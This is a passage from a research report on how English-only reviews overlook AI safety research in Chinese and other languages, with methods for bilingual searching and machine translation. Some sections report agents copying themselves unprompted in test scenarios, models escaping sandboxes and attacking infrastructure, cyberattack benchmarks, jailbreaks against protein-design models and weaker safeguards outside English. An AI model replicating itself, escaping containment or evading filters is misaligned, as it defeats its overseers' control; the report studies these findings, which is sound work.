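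Chinese companies may not share the doubts that Hannas and colleagues documented, which are only one part of a quickly changing debate. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AGI but not systems far beyond human ability.

### Findings from Chinese safety groups

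Some of the most detailed work by Chinese groups is on failures of AI agents. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario, a sudden rise in demand threatened to overload the system, and in another, the agent's operating resources were shrinking. They divided self-replication into four stages: the agent notices that something needs to be done, decides to copy itself, makes the copy and checks that it worked. More than half of the 21 models tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The scenarios gave the models a reason to copy themselves, so the result can't show how often agents would do it in ordinary use.

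The lab also worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, a test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The researchers thought existing tests were too easy, so they used networks of several computers, multi-step attacks, and real defensive software. Seven frontier models managed some simple attacks on a single weakness but did much worse on larger networks, and none got past the defenses. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks.

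PACEbench's 2025 conclusion about what models could do soon became outdated. TC260 writes in version 3.0 of its framework that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and broken out of their test environments. A reviewer can still use PACEbench's method, but not its results as evidence of what models can do now.

A third group, from Peking University and four other universities including Stanford and Princeton, studied models that design proteins. They built a test called SafeProtein from 429 known toxins and viral proteins. They tried to make the models reproduce these harmful proteins despite safety filters, and their highest success rate was 70%.

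In 2026 much of the work on agents was about OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China early in the year. Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for checking its security. Researchers from CAICT and two universities reported a flaw in OpenClaw and supplied a fix.

The three studies from 2025 are all in English, so an English-only rule would not exclude them from a review. It is unclear how often reviewers cite them. They came out too late for *AI Safety for Everyone* but in time for Bengio and colleagues' report. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 map is less likely to include the two from Shanghai, because the Shanghai AI Lab was not on its list of labs.

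### Is the Chinese work substantial?

People who think foreigners underestimate Chinese safety work can cite studies like these. The newsletter Import AI describes another, a roughly 100-page report in which the Shanghai AI Lab assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. Its findings resembled those of Western laboratories, despite the different political systems. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised several practices that Chinese rules require of companies, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They thought Chinese companies were more accountable than Western ones on some indicators, although no Chinese company ranked in the top three overall.

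Political interest in extreme risks also seems to be growing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But *Qiushi* did not call for slower development, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

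The main objection is that "AI safety" in China often means something else. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans mostly argue about safety and speed, while the main tension in China is between speed and the Party's control over information and society. Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security and the danger that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to turn people against each other.

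Lee argues that the people in China who work on frontier risks have much less power than the security and industrial ministries. In Lee's view, Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content than about a future catastrophe, because breaking those rules could ruin the company much sooner.

CAICT's own 2025 report supports part of this argument. CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Its finding about "sensitive categories" in DeepSeek's reasoning also seems closer to content control than to what most Western researchers call safety.

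The objection is weaker for TC260's framework. Version 3.0 lists four risks of models themselves: hallucinations, unreliable safety mechanisms, attacks through malicious instructions, and behavior that departs from what people intended. Only the description of malicious instructions mentions illegal content. All four are familiar subjects in English-language research.

A single safety test can cover both political content and physical danger, so reviewers can't simply include or exclude all work from China. Suppose a laboratory sends a chatbot 100 requests it should refuse. Sixty are about forbidden political subjects, and the chatbot refuses all of them. The other 40 are about weapons and hacking, and it refuses 30. Its overall refusal rate is 90%, but its rate for weapons and hacking is only 75%. A reviewer who took the overall rate from an English abstract as a measure of how the chatbot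 handles dangerous requests would overstate that rate by 15 points. Someone would have to read the Chinese text to find the separate results, if the laboratory published them.

Chinese laboratories do safety research on their own as well as through the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as a coalition of existing organizations, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, with limited resources. Those limits are a reasonable ground for doubt about the association, but they are weaker evidence for the further objection that there is not much safety work to find.

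### How many Chinese companies publish safety tests

Evidence that there is little for reviews to overlook comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 releases (3.6%). For nine of these (1.1% of the total), results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

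That leaves 13 releases for which the company had disclosed something about safety but not a result for that model:

857 − 31 − 813 = 13

The count is good evidence that these companies seldom publish safety test results for particular models. People usually can't look up a new model's results before using it, and a reviewer who wants to compare Chinese models will find very few results.

The total doesn't measure how often the companies test their models, because they can do so privately. DeepSeek reportedly evaluates frontier risks without publishing the results, according to Lee. The total also leaves out results that don't identify the model. CAICT tested 15 coding models from three of the nine companies but withheld most of the models' names. If it had named them all, and SemiAnalysis had accepted tests by an outside institute, the total would still have been low, at most 46 releases,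 or 5.4%.

The 3.6% may also be a poor guide to the most capable models. An average of 95 releases per company suggests that SemiAnalysis included many minor versions. If a company released a model in six sizes and published test results only for the largest, it could be counted as having results for one release in six, even though that release was probably the most capable. The count also goes back to 2021, when fewer people expected companies to publish such results, so the figure for 2026 alone could be higher. It covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show whether American companies publish results more often.

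SemiAnalysis counted disclosures by companies, not research, so its 3.6% figure can't be used to estimate how much Chinese safety research exists. The figure could be low even if universities and public laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab have published many safety papers and there is a large legal literature in Chinese.

Some companies have since become more open. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek has published a policy for assessing the risks of its models, with stricter requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. MiniMax disclosed that its new M4 model could break out of a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to selected research institutions in China.

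## Research in other languages, and safety tests of models in those languages

Researchers in Japan, South Korea, Latin America, France and Russia also publish part of their work in their own languages, and no one seems to have counted how much of it is about AI safety. Separately, most published safety research on language models covers only English, although safeguards often work less well in other languages. The two gaps may be connected, because people who test a model in Korean may also write about it in Korean.

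### Where research in other languages appears

A Université de Montréal study of 88 million scholarly articles found that English's share of the world total fell from 94% in 1990 to 85% in 2023, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Only Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew faster than English. French's share fell from 2.14% to 1.06%, according to Research Information's *English dominance in scholarly publishing declines, new languages gain ground*. These figures cover all fields, not just AI.

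The databases that reviewers usually search have an even higher share of English documents. In *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020), 90% of the documents in Scopus and 96% of those in the main Web of Science indexes were in English. Only 21% of the non-English documents in Scopus had a match in Web of Science, so a reviewer looking for papers in other languages has good reason to search both.

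Japan's main platform is J-STAGE, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency runs for academic societies. In November 2024 it had about 4,100 titles and 5.75 million articles, including conference proceedings (Kubota, 2024). More than 80% of the journals are free to read. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence publishes its peer-reviewed journal there, mostly in Japanese, and J-STAGE lists the journal as indexed in Scopus. So a reviewer could find some Japanese-language AI research in Scopus, but not with the English filter that Slattery and colleagues used.

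South Korea's national index, KCI, covers more than 2,300 journals and adds about 100,000 articles a year. People can search it on the Web of Science website, but only about 200 of its journals are also in the Core Collection, the site's main set of indexes, according to Web of Science's *KCI* page. A reviewer who searches only the Core Collection therefore misses about nine in ten KCI journals, so reviewers who report searching "Web of Science" should say which part they mean. OpenAlex includes some papers from South Korean and French national databases, but it does not fill the gap, because Zheng and colleagues found that few of its papers from either country are in a language other than English.

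Many Latin American journals belong to SciELO, an open-access network that also includes journals from Spain, Portugal and South Africa. In 2020 it indexed almost 20,000 papers in English, about 17,000 in Spanish and fewer than 9,000 in Portuguese, according to Inside Higher Ed, so more than half were in Spanish or Portuguese. The number in Portuguese had been falling since 2010, partly because Brazilian researchers publish in English with partners abroad, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study identifies a fall in the number of Brazilian scientific articles*. This decline and a worldwide gain for Portuguese can both be true, since the Montréal study covers many more journals and a longer period.

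French researchers deposit papers in HAL, a national open archive that accepts papers in French and English. Some AI research also appears at TALN, a language processing conference that published well over 1,000 papers in French between 2000 and 2020.

Russia has its own citation index. There is little evidence on how well Western databases cover Russian-language research, and some of it is old. *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (2015) found that more than 55% of the Russian-language science and engineering journals in either database were only in Scopus. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared about 5.9 million articles and reviews in Web of Science and OpenAlex. Web of Science labeled 1,978 of them (0.03%) as Russian and 773 (0.01%) as Japanese.

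### AI safety work in these literatures

No one seems to have counted the AI safety papers in J-STAGE, KCI, SciELO, HAL or the Russian index, under either the narrow or the broad definition of the field. The size of these databases is a poor guide to the number, because they cover every subject from medicine to history. But individual examples show that relevant work exists.

Japan's National Institute of Informatics developed AnswerCarefully, a set of prompts for testing how chatbots handle risky questions. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) used 48 of these prompts, all about private and sensitive information, in a joint test by government AI institutes. Canada's institute translated the set from Japanese into Cantonese and had to adapt prompts that mentioned Japanese media figures, who mean little to people elsewhere.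 The testers learned of the Japanese work because Japan took part in the project, not because someone found it in a database.

Under the "Bender rule", named after the linguist Emily Bender, authors should always name the language they study, even if it is English. The French study *Langues « par défaut » ?* (Ducel, Fort and colleagues, 2022) checked whether papers at TALN and at ACL, the main international conference on computational linguistics, followed this rule. In a hand-labeled sample of 550 papers, 73% of the French-language TALN papers named a language, compared with 55% of the ACL papers.

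Fanny Ducel's page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers, also lists a companion study that compares ACL with another international conference, LREC. Someone who reads only English could learn how ACL authors behave from this study, but could read about the comparison with TALN only in a short English abstract. A reviewer who counted the two papers as the same study in two languages would miss the comparison with TALN.

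### How often researchers study safety in other languages

Naming the language in which a model was tested matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in other languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, examined which languages safety researchers study. They collected nearly 300 papers from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", and discarded the 28% that were not about language model safety.

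They sorted the rest by topic: jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), toxicity and bias, false statements, privacy, policy, and alignment. They also recorded whether each paper covered only English, only one other language, or several. If a paper didn't name its language, they looked up its datasets. As a check, four pairs of annotators labeled some of the same papers, and they mostly agreed.

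| Year | English only | Another language or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

The gap between English-only papers and the rest grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, and Yong and colleagues conclude that the imbalance has become more pronounced. The imbalance grew in absolute terms because the whole field grew, but it did not grow as a proportion. English-only papers made up 78% of the total from 2020 to 2023 (51 of 65) and 77% in 2024.

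Mandarin Chinese was the second most studied language, but English appeared in almost ten times as many papers. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish mostly appeared in papers on several languages, which leave less room for problems specific to each. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. About half of the English-only papers never mentioned that they were about English, while all the papers that covered other languages named the languages they studied.

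These figures cover only ACL venues, which Yong and colleagues chose because they thought ACL covered more languages than machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, so the imbalance could be greater elsewhere. But the figures also leave out work on toxicity or bias whose abstracts don't use the word "safe" or "safety", and test results that CAICT and other institutes publish in Chinese. The finding that Mandarin gets a tenth as much coverage as English therefore may not hold for all safety tests.

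Companies also seem to have tested the safety of their models in fewer languages than the models support. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but the developers of only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. These figures are from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

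### Whether safeguards hold outside English

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed research on this question in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*. In May 2025 they searched Google Scholar with English terms such as "toxicity detection" and "multilingual", which returned about 2,500 results. They stopped at the tenth page, after two consecutive pages with nothing new. If each page showed the usual ten results, they looked at only about 100. The search gave them 43 papers, to which they added 19 from an earlier survey and 10 from an AI search tool. After removing duplicates, they read 68 papers in full and kept 43 of them.

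Krasnodębska and colleagues excluded papers that study only English but set no rule about the language a paper is written in. Their English search terms, however, made them unlikely to find papers written in Japanese or Korean. They also write that they left out papers on a single language because these resembled the others, although ten of the datasets they describe cover only one. Such a rule could exclude many local researchers, who have good reason to test only the language spoken around them. Krasnodębska and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed useful datasets for particular regions and invite others to submit them.

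In the 43 papers the review covered, models were typically safer in English than in other languages. Smaller models tuned for one language often did better than larger multilingual ones, which suggests that developers can reduce the gap. But only 11 of the papers proposed a remedy. The papers divided harms into such different categories that their results are hard to combine, and the review gives no average size for the gap.

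Many of the researchers had machine-translated their prompts from English. This can change a prompt's meaning, and it leaves out harms that the English prompt writers never considered. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asian languages, makes the same criticism of the data used to build most multilingual safeguard models, which filter unsafe content.

The joint government test suggests that the gap between English and other languages can be fairly small. Vij and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and people judged whether each response was acceptable. The other languages usually did slightly worse than English, and all stayed within about 10–15% of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. The order was reversed for privacy, where English did worse than the best of the other languages by about 8 points for one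 model and 14 for the other. The results come from a single run per language, and both models are now old.

The same test showed that a gap of this size is hard to measure. Another model's judgments differed from those of the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Errors that large could hide a real difference between languages or create a false one. Yet 26 of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed relied entirely on automated judgments.

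Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, report a more alarming figure. They gave ten models 6,000 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, translated into 12 South Asian languages, and found that the safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judgments differed in a single language. Suppose that agreement requires the same judgment in all 12 languages, and that a model's response is safe 84% of the time in each, independently of the others. All 12 responses would then be safe for only about 12% of prompts:

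0.84¹² ≈ 0.12

The result is good evidence that the models behaved inconsistently, but it doesn't show that nine responses in ten were unsafe.

An average can also make a model look safer than it is in some languages. Yong and colleagues point to an older model that averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in its weakest. A developer who looked only at the average could release the model without knowing that it was unsafe for speakers of that language.

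### How the two gaps could reinforce each other

Suppose a team in Seoul tests how a chatbot responds to Korean teenagers who mention self-harm, and publishes the results in a Korean journal that only the Korea Citation Index covers. If many teams did the same, an English-only reviewer might conclude that hardly anyone tests models in Korean. Developers who relied on the review would not know they could reuse the Korean prompts, and might translate English ones instead. Their tests would then miss some local harms that researchers in Korea had already studied.

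This is a hypothesis, because no one seems to have measured how many safety tests appear only in languages other than English. Some evidence supports parts of it. Ducel and colleagues found that the language people write in is related to the language they study. English was the most frequently named language in the English-language ACL papers, but it made up only 16% of mentions in the French-language TALN papers, where French was by far the most common. These papers cover language technology in general and date from 2020 or earlier, so the pattern may be different for safety research today.

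Even reviewers who specialize in other languages may read only papers written in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies on languages with little training data, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The reviewers found fewer safety tests for African languages than for languages of other regions. They acknowledge that they included only English-language studies and may have missed work published locally, so some of the seemingly missing tests could already exist.

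Peer review may push such work away from the main conferences. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for bias in 15,645 peer reviews of papers on language processing. They counted a comment as biased if the reviewer criticized or praised a paper for the language it studied instead of its scientific merit. They found bias in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language and 0.4% of reviews of papers on English. For negative bias alone, the figures were 10.5% and 0.4%. Most often, reviewers wanted authors to show that their results held in other languages, although they had never claimed this.

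Part of that difference follows from the definition, since a reviewer can't complain that a paper on English should have used English. The data also come mostly from accepted papers, so they can't show how many authors gave up and published locally. Yong and colleagues found that 25% of safety papers on a single non-English language appeared in workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers. This fits the idea that the main conferences are harder to get into, but these workshops publish in English too, so an English-only review can still include their papers.

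The undercount may still be small for technical tests, because researchers elsewhere have much the same reasons as researchers in China to publish technical work in English. Yong and colleagues cite English-language papers on disinformation in Bulgarian and offensive language in Nepali. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not search in Chinese, but they found 22 datasets that include Chinese, more than for any other non-English language. The undercount is more likely to be large for studies of local hospitals, schools or government services.

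Even a large undercount might not explain the whole testing gap. In the papers that Yong and colleagues examined, English appears almost ten times as often as Mandarin. If they had missed one Chinese-language paper on the safety of models in Mandarin for every paper on Mandarin they counted, and had missed none on English, the ratio would fall to about five to one. The counts would be equal only if they had missed about nine papers on Mandarin for each one they counted.

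## Ways to include other languages in a review

Reviewers can include other languages at every stage of a review, from the search to the final report. Translation is now cheap enough that its cost is no longer a good reason to leave most papers out. But reviewers still have to obtain the papers, check the translations and judge the research, and some of this requires people who read the language.

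### Searching in two languages

The reviewers in the stroke review described earlier added a Chinese database to their search, and half the studies in their review were then in Chinese. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Traditional Chinese Medicine Must Search Chinese Databases* reports that about half of the reviews in that field searched no Chinese database, although most eligible trials appear only in those databases. It advises reviewers to include Chinese-speaking colleagues from the start.

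Reviewers can translate their search terms by machine. *Assessing efficacy and safety of dynamic scalp acupuncture for post-stroke rehabilitation* describes a plan to do this. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but a correct translation can still be a poor search term. A program would translate "AI safety" as 人工智能安全, and a search for that exact phrase would miss a paper on 大模型安全, the safety of large models. Someone who knows the field has to supply the terms that Chinese researchers use.

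Suppose a team wants to know how often language models give harmful answers to requests in Chinese. It could search like this:

| | English-language search | Chinese-language search |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Scopus, Web of Science, OpenAlex, arXiv | CNKI, with Wanfang or VIP as a backup |
| Other sources | Websites of AI safety institutes and companies | Websites of CAICT, TC260 and the Shanghai AI Lab |
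| Model | "language model*", chatbot*, "generative AI" | 大模型, 语言模型, 生成式人工智能, 聊天机器人 |
| Safety | safe*, secur*, harm*, risk*, jailbreak* | 安全, 有害, 风险, 越狱 |
| Testing | test*, evaluat*, benchmark*, "red team*" | 测试, 评测, 评估, 基准, 红队 |
| Language tested | Chinese, Mandarin, multilingual | No terms |

A record has to match at least one term in each of the last four rows, and an asterisk stands for any ending. The Chinese search has no terms for the language tested because authors who write in Chinese may not mention that their prompts were also in Chinese. The backup database matters mainly because foreign subscribers can't always download everything in CNKI.

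Before running the search, the team should test it on papers it already knows are relevant. A researcher in China could supply 20. If the search finds only 12, the team can add terms used in the other eight. It then needs a second set of known papers to test the revised search, because the new terms came from the first set and will find it.

The next step is a pilot in which two bilingual reviewers separately screen the same 200 Chinese and 200 English records, chosen at random. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the criteria are unclear, for example about whether a chatbot's answer on a forbidden political subject counts as harmful. The pilot also gives a rough idea of the workload. If the Chinese search returned 4,000 records and six of the 200 were relevant, the team could expect about 120 relevant papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55 to 255.

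The team also needs a rule for when to stop screening. In *Measuring eHealth Literacy in the European Economic Area*, the reviewers used the ranking program ASReview for their English records and stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. By then they had read 2,523 of the 8,199 records from their first search. A run of 100 is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of the remaining records were relevant and in random order, the chance of such a run would be 37%:

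0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In that review, 1% of the unread records would be about 57 papers. The true figure is probably much lower, because the program moves promising records to the top, but the rule alone doesn't establish this. A safer rule is to read a random sample of 300 unread records and stop only if none is relevant. If 1% of the unread records were relevant, the sample would include none of them only about 5% of the time. The team should apply the rule to each language separately, since a program trained mostly on English records may rank Chinese ones last.

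Finally, some researchers publish the same test in both Chinese and English. The protocol for *Comparative effectiveness of horticultural therapy modalities for cognitive function and depressive symptoms* includes a check for such duplicates across databases in the two languages. Software that compares titles will usually miss them, but reviewers in AI safety could look for them by comparing the authors, the models tested and the number of prompts.

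### Bilingual reviewers

The most reliable way to screen Chinese papers is to have people read them in Chinese. The protocol for *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* describes how a Japanese team does the same with Japanese papers. Everyone on the team reads both Japanese and English. At least two reviewers screen each Japanese record in the original and enter the main findings in a shared English form. Where a term has no simple English equivalent, they record the Japanese wording next to an English summary. An AI safety team could do this with 安全, so that others can check whether "safety" or "security" was the better translation.

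Including other languages mainly requires more people, since every record needs two readers of its language. These readers will still sometimes disagree. In *Post-discharge outcome measurement tools in occupational therapy*, reviewers agreed on 87% of abstracts from Japanese databases and 82% of those from English ones. For full texts, they agreed on 77% of the Japanese papers and 89% of the English ones. Tests of translation software should therefore not treat every disagreement with a native speaker as a translation error.

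### Machine translation

Google Translate did poorly on Chinese in early tests. *Accuracy of data extraction of non-English language trials with Google Translate* (2012), a pilot study, found high agreement on every data item for eight of ten English articles but for none of the Chinese articles.

*Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports* (Balk, Chung and colleagues, 2013) describes another test, which used ten medical trials in each of five languages. Fluent readers extracted data from the originals, and researchers who did not know the language extracted the same data from machine translations. For Spanish, 93% of the items were correct more than half the time, the highest share of the five languages. Chinese had the lowest, at 78%. The researchers using translations usually extracted the study design correctly, but they often made errors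 in the trial results, which matter most in a meta-analysis.

The researchers also couldn't tell which translations to trust. For Chinese articles, they were right 88% of the time when they had little confidence in the translation and 73% of the time when they had more. With only ten articles per language, this may be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on a reader's sense that a translation looks fine.

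Google replaced much of the underlying technology over the next few years. Jackson, Kuriyama and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The Accuracy of Google Translate for Abstracting Data From Non-English-Language Trials* (2019), using 45 trials in nine languages, including Chinese. Data from the translations matched data from the originals for 91% of 6,370 items, according to Healio's *Google Translate accurately translates clinical trial data* (2019). Agreement ranged from 85% to 97% depending on the language. The 91% rate still means about 13 mismatches per article, though some probably reflect ordinary differences between readers.

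*Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* shows how a review team can use machine translation with limited human help. People translated the descriptions of treatments in the Chinese papers, and the reviewers used Google Translate for other passages. A Chinese-speaking team member then checked a random 10% of the data extracted this way and found no serious errors. This is a sensible compromise, but a small check can miss many errors. If the team member had checked 13 papers and found nothing wrong, up to about a fifth of the papers could still contain serious errors.

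### Language models

Language models can translate a paper, decide whether it meets the review's criteria, or extract data from the original text. *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?* (Khraisha, Put and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on papers in Arabic, French, Italian and Urdu. GPT-4 extracted 36% of the available information from these papers, compared with 75% from peer-reviewed English ones. It missed no relevant non-English papers in full-text screening, but there were only a handful.

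GPT-4 is now an old model, and later tests of other models look better. In *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment*, Lai, Liu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot on 107 trials of complementary medicine, and both were at least 95% accurate. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o screened abstracts and kept every study that human reviewers eventually included. But performance varies by model. Across the five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 found at least 90% of the relevant studies at the abstract stage, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%. A 2026 benchmark, *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that three models extracted mostly correct information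 but often left out important information.

None of these newer figures separates Chinese papers from the rest, and there seems to be no recent controlled test that does. The figures may also be too high. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 such evaluations published by December 2025. In 99.8% of them, the researchers did not report finalizing their set of test papers before they began adjusting the prompts. A prompt reworded until it works on one set of papers may work less well on new ones.

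Reviewers report mixed results with machine translation. *Physical measures of physical functioning as prognostic factors to predict outcomes* used ChatGPT to translate nine studies, one of them in Chinese, and had a bilingual person who knew the subject check the results. *Design, methods and populations of the CURV-24 study* used DeepL and Google Translate for most languages, but found the translations of Chinese and Persian papers poor and relied on colleagues who spoke those languages instead.

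| Test | Tool | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balk and colleagues | Google Translate | Five, including Chinese | 78% of items correct more than half the time for Chinese |
| Jackson and colleagues | Google Translate | Nine, including Chinese | 91% agreement overall |
| Khraisha and colleagues | GPT-4 | Arabic, French, Italian, Urdu | Found 36% of the data in non-English papers |
| Lai, Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Moonshot | No separate figures | At least 95% accurate |

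None of these tests used AI papers. Those might be easier because most are recent and machine-readable, or harder because their vocabulary changes quickly. For now, the safest way to use a language model is for a first pass that keeps any doubtful record, with someone who reads Chinese checking a random sample of the records it rejects.

### Is cost still a good reason to stay in English?

An earlier section estimated that 1,000 more records would give a broad survey like *AI Safety for Everyone* about 140 more papers to read. In 2013, when Balk and colleagues' assistant often had to copy text into Google Translate in blocks, a Chinese article generally took an hour, so 140 would have taken about 140 hours before anyone extracted any data. The CURV-24 team could upload a PDF to DeepL and get a translated PDF back. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health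 Information* (Elliott, Guitard and colleagues, 2026) lists Google Translate as free and paid plans for ChatGPT at up to $200 a month. A team should therefore now be able to afford to translate 140 papers, though it may still lack the money to pay people to read and check them.

Access can be a bigger problem than translation. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* set no language restriction and found 23 potentially relevant records that were not in English, 18 of them in Chinese. The reviewers couldn't get the full text of 12. For seven of those, the authors did not reply, and the other five were unavailable in the regional databases the reviewers tried. They had to judge all 12 by their English titles and abstracts, which did not require a translator.

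Technical terms also remain hard to translate. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o translate papers from English into 28 languages. When the model answered questions about the papers, it averaged 95.9% using the translations and 97.3% using the English originals. But a third of the 15 scientists who read translations of their own papers complained that the model had translated technical terms they would have left in English. Reviewers need translation into English, which this test didn't cover. A translator working from Chinese has to find the established English term, and a literal translation might hide that two papers study the same thing.

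Translation seems to matter less for judging quality. Jackson and colleagues found 87% agreement on the risk of bias, and Healio reports that only one disagreement in the quality ratings came from the translation, while the rest came from different readings of the quality standards. In AI safety, a reviewer could check whether the researchers named the exact model, published their prompts and had people judge the answers. CAICT's report on coding models would fail the first check even if it were translated perfectly, because CAICT withheld most of the models' names.

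### Do AI research tools favor English sources?

Some reviewers now use AI research assistants to find relevant papers. These tools retrieve documents and then give them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Either step could favor papers in English.

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested the second step in *Linguistic Nepotism*. They started with Reddit questions and English documents that answered them, and collected 792 statements whose correct citations they had verified. They then gave the documents to six open-weight models and checked whether each model cited the correct one. Between trials, they used machine translation to change the language of that document and kept the others in English.

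Every model cited the right document most accurately when that document was in English. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, cited it correctly 85.9% of the time in English and 74.1% in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points for Chinese across the six models, including the two Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company, and by as much as 37.6 points for Swahili. In another test with one relevant and one irrelevant document, the models made more mistakes when the irrelevant one was in English and the relevant one was not.

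The results changed when Ki and colleagues translated the questions into other languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the language of the question and the others were in English. A reviewer looking for Chinese papers should therefore ask in Chinese as well as in English.

These results don't show how commercial research assistants behave. Ki and colleagues supplied the documents themselves, so they did not measure whether a tool would find a Chinese paper. Finding it is probably the greater obstacle if the paper is only in CNKI. Developers may also be able to reduce the language preference. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) proposes a modified system and reports a significant reduction. Until someone tests the commercial tools, reviewers can use them to find extra papers but should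 not assume that a lack of Chinese citations means there are no relevant Chinese papers.

### Panels, newsletters and joint reviews

Reviewers can also rely on people who already follow Chinese research. This takes much less work than a bilingual search, but each person will choose different research to pass on.

A Chinese member of an international panel, such as the one that advises on the *International AI Safety Report*, can correct a false claim that nobody in China has studied a particular risk. But experts mention the work they happen to know, and governments are likely to nominate prominent researchers whose own work is already in English. A review with such a panel therefore still needs a repeatable search.

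ChinAI's subscribers voted for the translation of the CAICT report mentioned earlier, so the choice partly reflects what interests readers abroad. Concordia AI's collection of papers is more systematic because it has written criteria. It could point reviewers to Chinese groups they had overlooked, but it covers only frontier AI, and many of its papers are in English.

This selection matters more for some claims than for others. A single translated paper can refute the claim that no work exists on a topic, whatever the translator's reason for choosing it. But if six of the ten documents in a newsletter were about loss of control, reviewers would learn very little from that about how often Chinese researchers write about it. Translators could make their work more useful to reviewers by also translating a random sample of abstracts, or by listing the documents they considered and left out.

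In a joint review, Chinese and foreign researchers would write one protocol and apply the same criteria to both literatures. This would reduce selection bias, because they would choose papers according to the protocol rather than one person's taste. The Chinese members could also search databases that their colleagues can't fully use. But such a project depends on good relations between institutions, and the NeurIPS dispute showed how quickly those can break down.

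### What reviewers should report about language

The PRISMA 2020 reporting checklist has no separate item on language, but several of its items cover it. Under these items, reviewers should state their eligibility criteria, name every source they searched, and give the full search strategy for each database, including filters. They should also cite papers they excluded that had seemed to qualify, give the reasons, and discuss the limitations of their methods. Cochrane has withdrawn its own reporting standards and endorses PRISMA, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, which examined 2,271 reviews from Cochrane and two other publishers.

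Practice falls well short of this. In about 64% of those reviews, the reviewers did not make clear whether they had limited the review to certain languages or translated anything. Of the 482 teams that used human translators, 28% mentioned them only in the acknowledgments or in details about individual studies.

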